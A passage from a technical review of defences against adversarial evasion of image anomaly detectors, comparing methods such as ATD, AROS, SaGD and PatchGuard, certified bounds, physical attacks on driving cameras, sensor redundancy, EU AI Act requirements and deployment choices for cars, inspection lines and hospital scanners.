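Most of the earlier defences were tested with a 10-step attack, while ATD and ATOM were tested with 100 steps. The longer attack puts ATD at a disadvantage, so the difference in steps can't explain ATD's lead. A longer attack might also lower ALOE's figures further. AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, lowered ATD's AUROC under evasion only from 0.862 to 0.861.

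By the bound given earlier, the figures for attacked anomalies imply that at least 53% of them evade ATOM, at least 43% evade ALOE and at least 9% evade ATD at a threshold with 5% false alarms. ATD's true rate is probably much higher. If its scores followed the bell-shaped distributions in the earlier worked example, it would miss about 28% of anomalies without an attack and 54% with one.

ATOM's result also varied with the dataset. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, its AUROC under evasion was 0.728, almost the same as ATD's 0.739. ATOM still failed under the false-alarm attack, with an AUROC of 0.089.

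HAT was trained without outliers, yet it did better than ALOE, which was trained with them, when the anomalies were attacked. This weakens the argument that a defence needs outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that outliers help only if they resemble the anomalies in the test. ALOE's results fit this explanation. At 8/255 its AUROC was 0.757 and 0.743 on two sets of scene photographs, LSUN and iSUN, but between 0.434 and 0.521 on the other six sets.

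Much of ATD's robustness also comes from the feature extractor. With an ordinary extractor, its AUROC under evasion was 0.147. With the HAT extractor and a discriminator trained without attacks, it was 0.720, and training the discriminator on attacked images raised it to 0.862. It seems that adversarial training on normal images leaves anomalies exposed but also produces features that are harder for an attack to change, which a discriminator trained with anomalies can use.

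### AROS and stable equilibria

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, try to remove the effect of a perturbation after it has reached the features. Their detector, AROS, also begins with a classifier adversarially trained on normal images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features and samples fake anomalies from the regions where that distribution is thin, so it needs no outlier images. The features $z$ then pass through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that moves them along a learned flow for a fixed time:

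$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z)$$

Training pushes the features of normal images and of fake anomalies towards points where the flow stops, called equilibria. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if the flow carries nearby points back to it. A final layer classifies the equilibrium that the features reached.

Stability guarantees that features recover from sufficiently small changes, but it doesn't determine how small those changes must be. For example, the one-dimensional flow given by $h(z) = z - z^3$ has stable equilibria at −1 (normal) and 1 (anomalous). An anomaly whose feature starts at 0.3 flows to 1. If an attack moves the feature to 0.1, it still flows to 1, and the perturbation disappears. If the attack moves it to −0.1, it flows to −1 and the detector classifies the anomaly as normal. The guarantee also applies only to changes in the features, which a perturbation of 8/255 to the image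 may move a long way.

The AROS loss encourages stability through the matrix of derivatives of $h$. Small perturbations decay if every diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. As printed, one term of the loss has a minus sign that rewards positive diagonal entries, although the condition requires negative ones. The sign is worth checking when reimplementing AROS.

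AROS's designers tested the detector with CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 images as anomalies, both attacked at 8/255. An attack with 1,000 steps and ten random starts lowered its AUROC from 0.882 to 0.801. AutoAttack lowered it to 0.789, and an adaptive version of AutoAttack lowered it to 0.764. These figures are far above those the designers report for earlier defences.

One of their ablations is a reason to test the result further. AROS still had an AUROC of 0.567 under attack when they replaced its adversarially trained feature extractor with an ordinary one. The flow receives only the features, so if an attacker can give an anomaly nearly the same features as a normal image, the rest of the detector will treat the two alike, however stable it is. Attacks at 8/255 can usually do this to an ordinary extractor, and the AUROC of ATD with an ordinary extractor fell to 0.029 when both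 sets were attacked.

Stable dynamics may therefore be weakening the attack's gradient. In the flow $dz/dt = -2z$, the derivative of the final state with respect to the starting point is $e^{-2t}$, or about 0.00005 after five units of time. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack unless numerical errors change the sign. The AutoAttack results count against this explanation without ruling it out. A more direct test would ignore the flow and alter each anomaly to move its features toward those of a normal image, then run the whole detector on the altered image.

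### What the re-tests of ATD show

Researchers who proposed later defences re-tested ATD. The table compares one set of their results with the original ones, all with CIFAR-10 as normal data and a budget of 8/255.

| Test | Anomalies | Steps | ATD's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, anomalies attacked | Eight sets | 100 | 0.943 → 0.862 |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, both attacked | Eight sets | 100 | 0.943 → 0.693 |
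| Mirzaei and Mathis, both attacked | LSUN | 1,000 | 0.960 → 0.681 |
| Mirzaei and Mathis, both attacked | Places | 1,000 | 0.925 → 0.598 |
| Mirzaei and Mathis, both attacked | SVHN | 1,000 | 0.879 → 0.390 |
| Mirzaei and Mathis, both attacked | CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 0.820 → 0.371 |

The drop from 0.862 to 0.371 does not necessarily refute the original result, because the two figures differ in the attacked set, the anomalies and the number of steps. When both tests attack both sets, the result on LSUN is close to the original average. Mirzaei and Mathis themselves attribute the lower figures partly to harder anomalies, since the original average includes handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 images.

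These re-tests may not be fully independent. ALOE's AUROCs without an attack match the 2022 figures to three digits on CIFAR-100, Places, LSUN and iSUN, and its AUROCs under attack are each exactly 0.009 lower than before. A new attack with 1,000 steps would be unlikely to lower all four by the same amount. Mirzaei and Mathis also report results for ATD and ALOE on LSUN and iSUN that do not change when the normal data is CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, which looks like a copying error. Their averages over all datasets under attack, 0.740 for AROS and 0.374 for ATD, are therefore hard to interpret.

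### Sharpness-aware training

A much higher figure comes from Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. Their method, SaGD, trains only on attacked normal images and scores an image by its distance to a nearby training image in feature space. It also looks for weights $\theta$ at which the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, because adversarial training tends to produce a loss with sharp peaks. In its basic form, with learning rate $\eta$ and a small distance $\rho$, the update is

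$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L\!\left(\theta + \rho\, \frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}\right)$$

so each step uses the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. SaGD uses a version of this update for curved feature spaces.

On CIFAR-10, SaGD had an AUROC of 0.958 without an attack and 0.947 under PGD at 8/255. Li and colleagues used a software library of attacks on classifiers and describe no change of objective, so the attack probably did not target the anomaly score. The result is therefore not strong evidence that a defence can do without outliers.

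Their results suggest that the attacks did not target the detector's score. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, SaGD's AUROC rose from 0.873 to 0.881 under PGD. An attack on the score should not make detection easier, because it could leave the images unaltered. The undefended Mahalanobis detector kept an AUROC of 0.736 at 8/255, whereas a direct attack by Chen and colleagues, at half that budget and on a different network, left 0.011. Even ATD had a higher AUROC in this test (0.796) than when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked its score on both sets (0.693).

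The sharpness-aware step raised the average AUROC over clean and attacked images only from 0.945 to 0.948, but it reduced FPR95 from 32.4% to 27.7%. Removing adversarial training lowered the average AUROC to 0.804. SaGD may be robust to attacks on its own score, but these experiments don't test that.

### PatchGuard and other defences for inspection

A detector for manufactured parts usually has no photographs of defects to train on, and photographs of unrelated objects are poor substitutes. *PatchGuard* therefore creates artificial defects. Nafez and colleagues first find which regions of a normal image most affect a pretrained classifier's output. They repeat this on several mildly altered copies and multiply the resulting maps to keep only the regions that matter in every copy. These usually belong to the object instead of the background.

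They then choose a point in such a region and place a rectangle over it, randomly rotated by up to 45 degrees. Its sides are between 5% and 30% of the image's width and height. Strong distortions inside the rectangle produce the defect. Because they know where the rectangle is, they have the correct label for every pixel. The detector trains on normal images, synthetic defects and attacked versions of both.

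The detector is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and computes each patch's new features as a weighted average over other patches. These weights are called attention. An extra loss term encourages each patch in the last layer to spread its attention over more of the others. In an experiment on brain scans, AUROC fell less under attack for images with more widely spread attention.

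Spreading attention helps most when the attacker can change only part of the image. Suppose a patch's output is a weighted average of four values. If all the weight is on one value, changing that value by 1 changes the output by 1. If each value has a weight of 0.25, the same change shifts the output by only 0.25. But an attacker who can change all four values by 1 changes the output by 1 in both cases. *PatchGuard* doesn't prove that spreading attention forces attackers to use larger perturbations, because its theoretical argument derives only an upper limit on the size they need, and smaller perturbations may still work even if that limit rises.

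The measured robustness is still much better than that of undefended detectors. The table gives detection AUROC under 1,000-step attacks on both sets at 8/255. The last column covers the seven undefended detectors described earlier.

| Dataset | PatchGuard, no attack | PatchGuard, attacked | Undefended, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 0.881 | 0.711 | 0.980 to 0.999 |
| VisA | 0.885 | 0.743 | 0.887 to 0.995 |
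| BTAD | 0.853 | 0.821 | 0.871 to 0.985 |
| MPDD | 0.854 | 0.686 | 0.913 to 0.996 |
| WFDD | 0.842 | 0.650 | 0.940 to 1.000 |
| DTD-Synthetic | 0.915 | 0.605 | 0.658 to 0.991 |

On MVTec AD, the AUROC of every undefended detector fell below 0.14 under the same attack. Three earlier defences did no better, scoring 0.049 to 0.110 under attack and only 0.615 to 0.716 without one. One of them was RODEO, which suggests that a defence developed on small photographs of everyday objects may not work on high-resolution inspection images.

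Khan and Krawczyk's few-shot detector ranks unaltered MVTec AD images better than PatchGuard does, but it was tested against a much shorter attack, so the results under attack don't show which defence is more robust.

Purification, another approach, adds enough noise to an image to drown out a perturbation, then removes both with a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noisy images into clean ones. In inspection, a model trained only on normal products may also remove a scratch. The detector then has to treat the difference between the original and cleaned images as evidence of a defect, or purification will help the attacker. Cao and colleagues built a diffusion-based defence for industrial images, but chose much smaller budgets than the 8/255 used against PatchGuard, so success at those budgets would not show that the defence withstands the larger attack.

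### The price on unaltered images

PatchGuard's AUROC of 0.881 means that it ranks a random defective product below a random normal one in 11.9% of pairs. The undefended detectors on MVTec AD do so in 0.1% to 2.0% of pairs. A factory that never faces an attack would have many more missed defects or false alarms with PatchGuard than with an undefended detector.

Defences differ in how much clean performance they give up. With the same score, HAT had a higher AUROC than standard adversarial training both with and without an attack. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AROS also beat ATD on clean images, with an AUROC of 0.882 compared with 0.820. DHM, an undefended detector, reached 1.000 on clean images but fell to 0.018 under attack. Neither a high nor a low clean AUROC guarantees robustness.

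When only anomalies are attacked, AUROC makes it possible to estimate how common attacks must be before a defence pays off. If a share $q$ of anomalies is attacked, the AUROC over all anomalies is

$$(1-q)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} + q\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{attacked}}$$

The undefended vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.995 on clean inputs and 0.495 under attack at 8/255. ATD had 0.943 and 0.862. The detectors' average AUROCs, weighted by the share of attacks $q$, are equal when $q$ is about 12%, so ATD ranks anomalies better on average if attacks are more common than that. This figure is only a guide because it treats all missed anomalies as equally serious. The transformer also faced a shorter attack than ATD, so the true break-even share may be lower.

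### Upper limits from interval bounds

All the figures so far depend on which attacks researchers tried. A certified bound instead guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can lower the anomaly score below a given value. GOOD, by Bitterwolf and colleagues, and ProoD, by Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), obtain such bounds with methods close to interval bound propagation.

The method replaces every number in the network with a range. For example, take a network with two inputs, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and a budget of 0.1, so the inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5]. It has two neurons:

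$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) \qquad\qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, so $h_1$ does too. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.3. Suppose the gap between the logits of two classes is $g = 2(h_1 - h_2) - 1.6$. On the unaltered input, $g$ is 0 and each class gets a probability of 50%. Combining the ranges gives

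$$2(0.7 - 0.3) - 1.6 = -0.8 \;\le\; g \;\le\; 2(1.1 - 0) - 1.6 = 0.6$$

The top softmax probability is therefore at most $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 69%. If the detector flags every input whose top probability is below 80%, no perturbation within this budget can evade it.

The bound is safe but loose. For $g$ to reach −0.8, $x_1$ would have to be 0.4 to minimise $h_1$ and, at the same time, 0.6 to maximise $h_2$. The true range of $g$ is −0.4 to 0.4, which limits the top probability to 60%. In a deep network, the looseness grows with each layer, and the bound for an ordinary classifier soon becomes useless. Training therefore has to keep the ranges narrow and confidence on outliers low, which restricts the network.

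ProoD confines this restriction to a separate discriminator and leaves the classifier to train normally. If the discriminator's probability of "normal" is certified to be at most $b$, mixing the classifier's output with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes gives

$$\max_k p_k(x+\delta) \;\le\; b + \frac{1-b}{K}$$

With ten classes and a $b$ of 0.3, the confidence can't exceed 0.37, whatever the classifier's own output.

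A guaranteed AUROC uses the lowest score that the proof allows for each anomaly. Suppose four normal inputs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and three anomalies have guaranteed scores of at least 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05. The anomalies score higher than three, two and none of the normal inputs, so the guaranteed AUROC is 5/12, or 0.42. The true AUROC under the strongest possible evasion attack is at least this high. Testing with an attack gives an upper bound instead, so ATD's 0.862 at 8/255 means that its worst-case AUROC is 0.862 or lower.

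Certified and measured results also tend to use different budgets. The CIFAR-10 example by Bitterwolf and colleagues, described earlier, allowed changes of up to 0.01, about a third of 8/255, so its guarantee doesn't extend to 8/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues write that certified defences can't compete with adversarial training at 8/255, but give no measurements. A fair comparison would attack both kinds of defence at the same budget and report any guarantee.

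### What randomised smoothing certifies

Randomised smoothing needs no bounds on individual neurons. The detector scores many copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and raises an alarm if more than half of the copies score above the threshold. If a share $q$ of all possible noisy copies would do so, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(q)$$

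can turn the alarm off. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and most of the old and new clouds overlap.

ROSS did best under attack with noise of 0.1, which gives these guarantees for a CIFAR-10 image. The last column converts each ℓ2 size into the largest ℓ∞ budget it fully covers.

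| Noisy copies above the threshold | Certified ℓ2 size | Certified ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 0.10 | 0.5/255 |
| 97.7% | 0.20 | 0.9/255 |
| 99.9% | 0.31 | 1.4/255 |

Certifying a budget of 8/255 with 99.9% of noisy copies above the threshold would require a $\sigma$ of about 0.56, more than half the full brightness range. Few anomalies would be recognisable through that much noise.

The detector also has to estimate $q$ from a limited number of copies. If all 25 copies score above the threshold, the true share is at least 88.7% with 95% confidence, which certifies perturbations with an ℓ2 size of at most 0.12. Certifying a larger perturbation takes many more copies.

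### Changes outside the training budget

A detector trained against ℓ∞ perturbations may be far less robust to perturbations bounded in another norm. For example, one linear score on a CIFAR-10 image might put a weight of 1 on a single value, while another spreads the same total weight evenly over all 3,072 values. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can move either score by 0.031, so the two look equally robust in an ℓ∞ test. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 can move the concentrated score by 0.5 but the spread-out one by only 0.009.

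Non-adversarial damage to an image can also fall outside the training budget. Mirzaei and Mathis tested 15 common corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and compression, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. Adversarial training gave ALOE and ATD almost no advantage on these corruptions. Their mean AUROCs were 0.715 and 0.737, compared with 0.725 for VOS, an undefended detector. Gaussian noise alone lowered ATD's AUROC from 0.820 to 0.592.

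AROS did better, with a mean of 0.818 over the 15 corruptions and 0.843 under Gaussian noise. These results suggest that its robustness isn't confined to one norm, but the corruptions were not optimised against it.

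## Deciding how far to rely on an anomaly score

When engineers measure an evasion rate with PGD, they assume that someone can change an image before it reaches the detector. To decide how far a system should rely on the detector's score, they also need to know who could make that change, where they could make it and what happens if the detector misses an anomaly. The answers differ for a car, an inspection line and a medical scanner.

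| System | Where someone could alter the input | Who could do it | What a missed anomaly can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | The obstacle or the road around it; the camera feed | Anyone at the roadside; an intruder in the car's computers | The car drives into the crate |
| Inspection line | The part itself; images on the factory network | A supplier of faulty parts; an employee or intruder | A defective part reaches a customer |
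| Medical scanner | Image files on their way to the software | Hospital staff, an intruder or an outside clinic that sends scans | The software gives a confident reading of a kind of scan it never learned to read |

Here too, the default is to assume that the attacker has full access to the detector, since anyone can buy a car and take its computer apart. The remaining question is where the attacker could act.

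The harm from a missed anomaly depends on what the system does with a low score. If a radiologist reads every scan, a missed anomaly may do little harm. But a missed anomaly can delay a diagnosis if the software removes scans from the radiologist's list when the anomaly score is low and the automatic reading is normal.

One way to decide how far to rely on the detector is to assume that it never raises an alarm, which is the worst an evasion attack can achieve. If the rest of the system would still be safe enough and false alarms are harmless, modest evidence of robustness will do. Otherwise, the safety case depends on the detector's worst-case performance.

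### The dispute over pixel-level attacks

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* that attacks on a whole image aren't feasible on a real road, because they require control over the digital image. A sceptic could add that someone who can rewrite a car's camera feed in real time could replay footage of an empty road, and might be able to suppress the alarm or interfere with the brakes, all without computing a gradient. On this view, pixel-level robustness adds little protection because the attacker already has other ways to cause harm, and the effort should go into handling natural changes such as new objects, weather and cameras.

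Anomaly detectors can make large errors even without an attacker. Shoeb and colleagues report that RbA, the method with the best pixel-level precision-recall result on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle benchmark, flagged 0.08% of normal pixels there at a threshold that caught 95% of anomalous ones. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, it flagged 22.57%. For LR, the method with the best object-level result on the first benchmark, the figure rose from 0.20% to 100%. LR relies on a model that masks an object only when prompted, which may explain why some obstacles were impossible to separate from the road.

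The drop is surprising because LostAndFound-NoKnown is the benchmark that resembles the Cityscapes training images in lighting, camera settings and location. A change of scenery therefore can't explain it, and the kinds of obstacle or their sizes may matter more. An engineer who tested only for bad weather could miss this problem.

Attacks may also be rare. In the earlier worked example, the detector missed 9% of unaltered anomalies and 74% of those attacked at 2/255. Out of a million anomalies, it would miss 90,000 without any attacks. If someone attacked one in 10,000 of them, that would add 65 misses.

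The other side can reply that this average is the wrong measure, because attackers choose when and where to act. The 65 extra misses could all happen on one fast road, and an attack that works on one car may work on every car with the same software. Simpler sabotage, such as freezing or cutting the video feed, also tends to leave traces and can trigger a fault warning. A slightly altered feed looks normal to anyone who reviews the recording, so the crash looks like an ordinary detection failure.

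Some attackers can alter images without breaking into a system. When a hospital accepts scans from outside clinics, or a manufacturer accepts inspection photographs from a supplier, an outsider legitimately controls every pixel. The supplier has a motive to hide defects. An altered photograph of the defective part is harder to dispute later than a photograph of a good part, because the altered one still shows the correct serial number and surface marks.

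Worst-case tests can also expose a weakness that matters even without an attacker. If a change of one brightness level pushes a detector below chance, its score depends on something other than what people see in the image. But this is limited evidence about natural failures, because random noise moves a score far less than an attack of the same size, and adversarial training gave ALOE and ATD almost no advantage on common corruptions. A detector can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so neither test can replace the other.

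Much of the disagreement is about who has access to the detector's input. If the camera feed is well protected and outsiders can't submit images, the sceptics have the better case and natural variation deserves most of the testing effort. If outsiders supply the images, a pixel-level attack is an ordinary threat. A public road falls between these cases because anyone can alter the scene, though few people can edit the image itself.

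### What physical tests have found

People who design physical attacks usually don't try to make them invisible. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, reports that digital attacks usually fail in the physical world because imaging conditions vary, so researchers use visible patterns instead. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) also describes physical attacks as often unconstrained and conspicuous. An ℓ∞ budget of a few brightness levels doesn't describe such patterns, and current certified bounds don't cover them.

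Digital tests still provide some evidence of how an attack will perform physically. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) tested printed patterns meant to hide people from object detectors. The patterns were less effective outside simulation, but their simulated and physical performance correlated well.

Nesti and colleagues tested printed adversarial patterns against segmentation networks for driving in increasingly realistic settings. When they inserted a large pattern into Cityscapes images, one network's mean IoU fell to 0.01, compared with 0.67 for a random pattern of the same size. When they placed patterns on roadside billboards in a driving simulator, their strongest attack lowered mean IoU by only 0.02 to 0.13 compared with a random pattern.

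Nesti and colleagues put a printed adversarial poster outdoors. It altered a significant area of the network's output, which a random poster did not, but it didn't affect distant parts of the scene. The effect also weakened as the poster moved away from the camera. They therefore question whether such attacks matter in practice for driving.

The outdoor result is too limited to show that segmentation is safe. The test covered only one network, the one found most robust on Cityscapes, and couldn't include the strongest attack. The attack used was also designed to cause errors across the whole scene. Someone hiding a crate needs to affect only one small area, so a pattern with local effects could be enough if it lies beside the crate.

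Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, tested the opposite failure. They placed posters that resemble road surface in front of a car to make a camera-based 3D detector report a vehicle that wasn't there. In digital tests on six detectors, this worked in 37% to 63% of attempts, compared with 1% to 8% for random posters. The physical results varied with the conditions:

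| Condition | False vehicle reported |
|---|---|
| Sunlit | 49.4% (170 of 344) |
| Partly covered | 43.8% (92 of 210) |
| Wrinkled poster | 40.2% (103 of 256) |
| Shaded | 28.3% (78 of 276) |
| Indoors | 19.5% (57 of 292) |

These rates don't show how often a production car would brake. Wang and colleagues trained their own detector for the test camera, and they note that a driving system would probably dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames. They also point out, in the sceptics' favour, that hiding a real object usually requires access to it, whereas causing a false alarm doesn't. An attacker who leaves the crate in the road does have access to it, but could also paint it the colour of asphalt.

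In the newest of these studies, *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns, without optimised perturbations, to mislead stereo cameras, which estimate distance by matching points between two views. On one commercial camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, an attack lasting half a second could trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In simulation, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h.

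This result shows that an attacker needs neither access to the pixels nor knowledge of the network. But Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that such errors can also happen naturally. A fence with regular stripes can cause them. A test designed around an attacker therefore found a fault that ordinary driving could also trigger, which is the best argument for running such tests even if attackers are rare.

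None of these studies measured evasion of an anomaly score, and there seems to be no published physical test of one, so the physical evasion rate for the crate is unknown. It would be wrong to substitute a digital rate at 8/255, which comes from a different kind of change, or the 49.4% from the road posters, which counts false objects.

### Adding a second sensor

Designers often respond to an unreliable detector by adding another. Suppose 74% of attacked anomalies get past a car's camera-based anomaly detector, and an independent sensor such as a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, misses 5% of obstacles. If either one can make the car brake, the car hits an attacked obstacle only when both miss it, which has a probability of 0.74 × 0.05, or 3.7%.

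The general formula uses the second sensor's miss rate among the objects that the first one missed:

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = \Pr(\text{first misses}) \times \Pr(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

The two rates multiply directly only if the errors are independent. The table compares independent errors with the worst possible overlap.

| Situation | First misses | Second misses | Both miss, independent errors | Both miss, worst overlap |
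|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9% | 5% | 0.45% | 5% |
| Attack affects only the first | 74% | 5% | 3.7% | 5% |
| Attack partly transfers | 74% | 60% | 44% | 60% |
| Attack transfers almost fully | 74% | 99% | 73% | 74% |

Correlated errors raise the joint miss rate more without an attack than with one. Under attack, the first detector misses 74% of anomalies, so complete overlap between the two detectors' errors raises the joint miss rate only from 3.7% to 5%. Without an attack, the same overlap raises it from 0.45% to 5%, an elevenfold increase.

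The camera and lidar probably miss some of the same obstacles, because small, distant objects are hard for most sensors to detect. Suppose a tenth of obstacles are small and distant. The camera misses 54% of these and 4% of the rest, and the lidar misses 41% and 1%. The overall miss rates are still 9% and 5%. But even if the errors are independent within each group, both sensors miss the same obstacle 2.25% of the time, five times the 0.45% you would get by multiplying the overall rates.

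An attack that transfers does much more damage, because it raises the second detector's miss rate too. Two anomaly scores computed from the same image are especially vulnerable to such attacks. For example, the perturbations aimed at TriScore also evaded five simpler detectors at least 99% of the time. Running MSP alongside an energy score is therefore poor protection, even if the two make different mistakes on ordinary anomalies.

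A change to the camera's pixels can't alter a lidar measurement, so lidar is a better second check against that attack, but Wang and colleagues list other attacks that target lidar with laser signals or specially shaped objects. The systems Bhupathiraju and colleagues evaluated included a model that combines stereo vision with lidar. If software merges the two sensors' data before making a decision, an error in one can affect the other's contribution.

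The rule for combining the alarms also matters. If the car brakes only when both sensors raise an alarm, the attack succeeds whenever either one misses the crate, which happens 75.3% of the time if their errors are independent. Designers may still choose this rule to avoid unnecessary braking. If each sensor raises a false alarm in 5% of normal scenes, a car that brakes on either alarm will brake unnecessarily in almost 10% of them, and an attacker who wants the car to stop needs to fool only one of the two sensors.

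Checking successive video frames also gives a false sense of safety. A pattern painted on a crate stays there in every frame, so a detector that misses it once is likely to miss it again. If the detector has a 26% chance of catching the attacked crate in each frame, its chance of catching it at least once in ten frames is probably lower than the 95% expected if the frames were independent.

The only reliable way to find the joint miss rate is to measure it with both sensors observing the same attacked objects. If no joint miss occurs in 300 separate encounters, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, but 300 frames from one encounter would not support that claim.

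### What the rules and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, may provide this resilience. The systems must also be resilient against attempts by unauthorised people to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples.

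The EU AI Act covers both natural faults and attacks, but it sets no norm, budget or maximum evasion rate. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and providers to state accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Nolte et al. (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and want to bring the legal terms closer to those of machine-learning research. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* guidance suggests that providers document error rates and limits, and keep reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. This documentation could include an evasion curve with the threshold and attack stated.

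The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* by the transport partnership ERTICO. High-risk requirements, including Article 15, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

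The three systems fall under these rules in different ways:

- **Cars.** Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144, which govern the type approval and general safety of vehicles, appear in the Act's title among the laws it amends, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under Article 2(2), Article 15 doesn't apply directly to products under these laws. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules. ERTICO gives vehicle safety components as an example of what the 2028 date covers, which could mislead a manufacturer of type-approved cars.
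- **Inspection lines.** The Omnibus says that a system used solely for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety has no safety function. A detector that looks for cosmetic scratches is therefore unlikely to count as a safety component. One that looks for cracks in brake discs has a stronger claim to a safety function, but whether Article 15 applies also depends on the product or machine it belongs to.
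- **Medical scanners.** The Act as adopted in 2024 lists medical-device law in Section A of Annex I, where its requirements apply alongside the sector's own. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit specific requirements where the sector's law already gives equivalent protection.

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address road vehicles. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Developers who follow it are expected to look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, including ones nobody has yet identified. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers a striped fence that confuses a stereo camera but not the same stripes projected by an attacker. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI components in vehicles, including harm from inadequate outputs.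 Neither document sets a pass mark for resistance to evasion.

The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, is more useful for describing the attacker. This voluntary guidance classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and also uses "evasion" to mean altering inputs at the time of use. An assessor can use its categories to check that a test report covers the whole threat model, but still has to decide which attacks are plausible for the system.

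### Three deployment decisions

A high score can reasonably make the car slow down, but a low score should never count as proof that the road is clear. Under this rule, a missed crate leaves the car no worse off than it would be without the detector. Before claiming more, the manufacturer should run the digital attacks, then place obstacles on a closed track with and without patterns nearby, in several kinds of light. It should measure whether the whole system responds in time in each encounter.

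Those trials must include the software around the score. Shoeb and colleagues note that road benchmarks test for obstacles only within the road area, which in practice is often identified by another network. If an attack makes that network label the crate as something outside the road, the system may ignore a high anomaly score. Some leading methods are also too large to run in real time in a car, so the manufacturer has to repeat the tests on the smaller model it installs. The trials must also cover the car's response to an alarm, because an animal calls for a different response from lost cargo, and Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how detection affects planning.

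For the inspection line, protecting the camera feed is probably a higher priority than adversarial training. If the camera signs each image cryptographically, the detector's computer can reject any image that someone altered in transit. Signing doesn't reduce detection performance, whereas PatchGuard ranked clean parts noticeably worse than undefended detectors did. Signing doesn't help if an intruder controls the camera or a supplier alters the part itself.

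The factory can check for natural drift by sending known defective parts down the line. If the detector normally misses 9% of them, about two in 20 should pass. If 15 pass, a lamp may have failed or someone may have tampered with the system. The test parts should look like ordinary production, because an attacker who recognises them can leave them alone. Where a missed defect could injure someone, the factory should add a different kind of measurement, such as ultrasound, that doesn't depend on the camera's score.

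A hospital should first check the detector on scans from its own machines, since a new scanner or protocol can shift the scores without any attacker. If the hospital accepts scans from outside, it should also ask for an evasion test that gives the attacker full access to the pixels. The budget for that test should take into account how scans are converted to images. CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units, and software converts a chosen range of them to brightness. With a range of 80 units, a budget of 8/255 allows a change of about 2.5 units. With a range of 2,000 units, it allows about 63, which is more than the usual difference between fresh blood and brain tissue, so the attack could erase a haemorrhage instead of hiding it from the detector.

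Until such a test exists for this detector and these scanners, the hospital can use high scores to send scans to a radiologist sooner, but it shouldn't use low scores to take scans off the radiologist's list.
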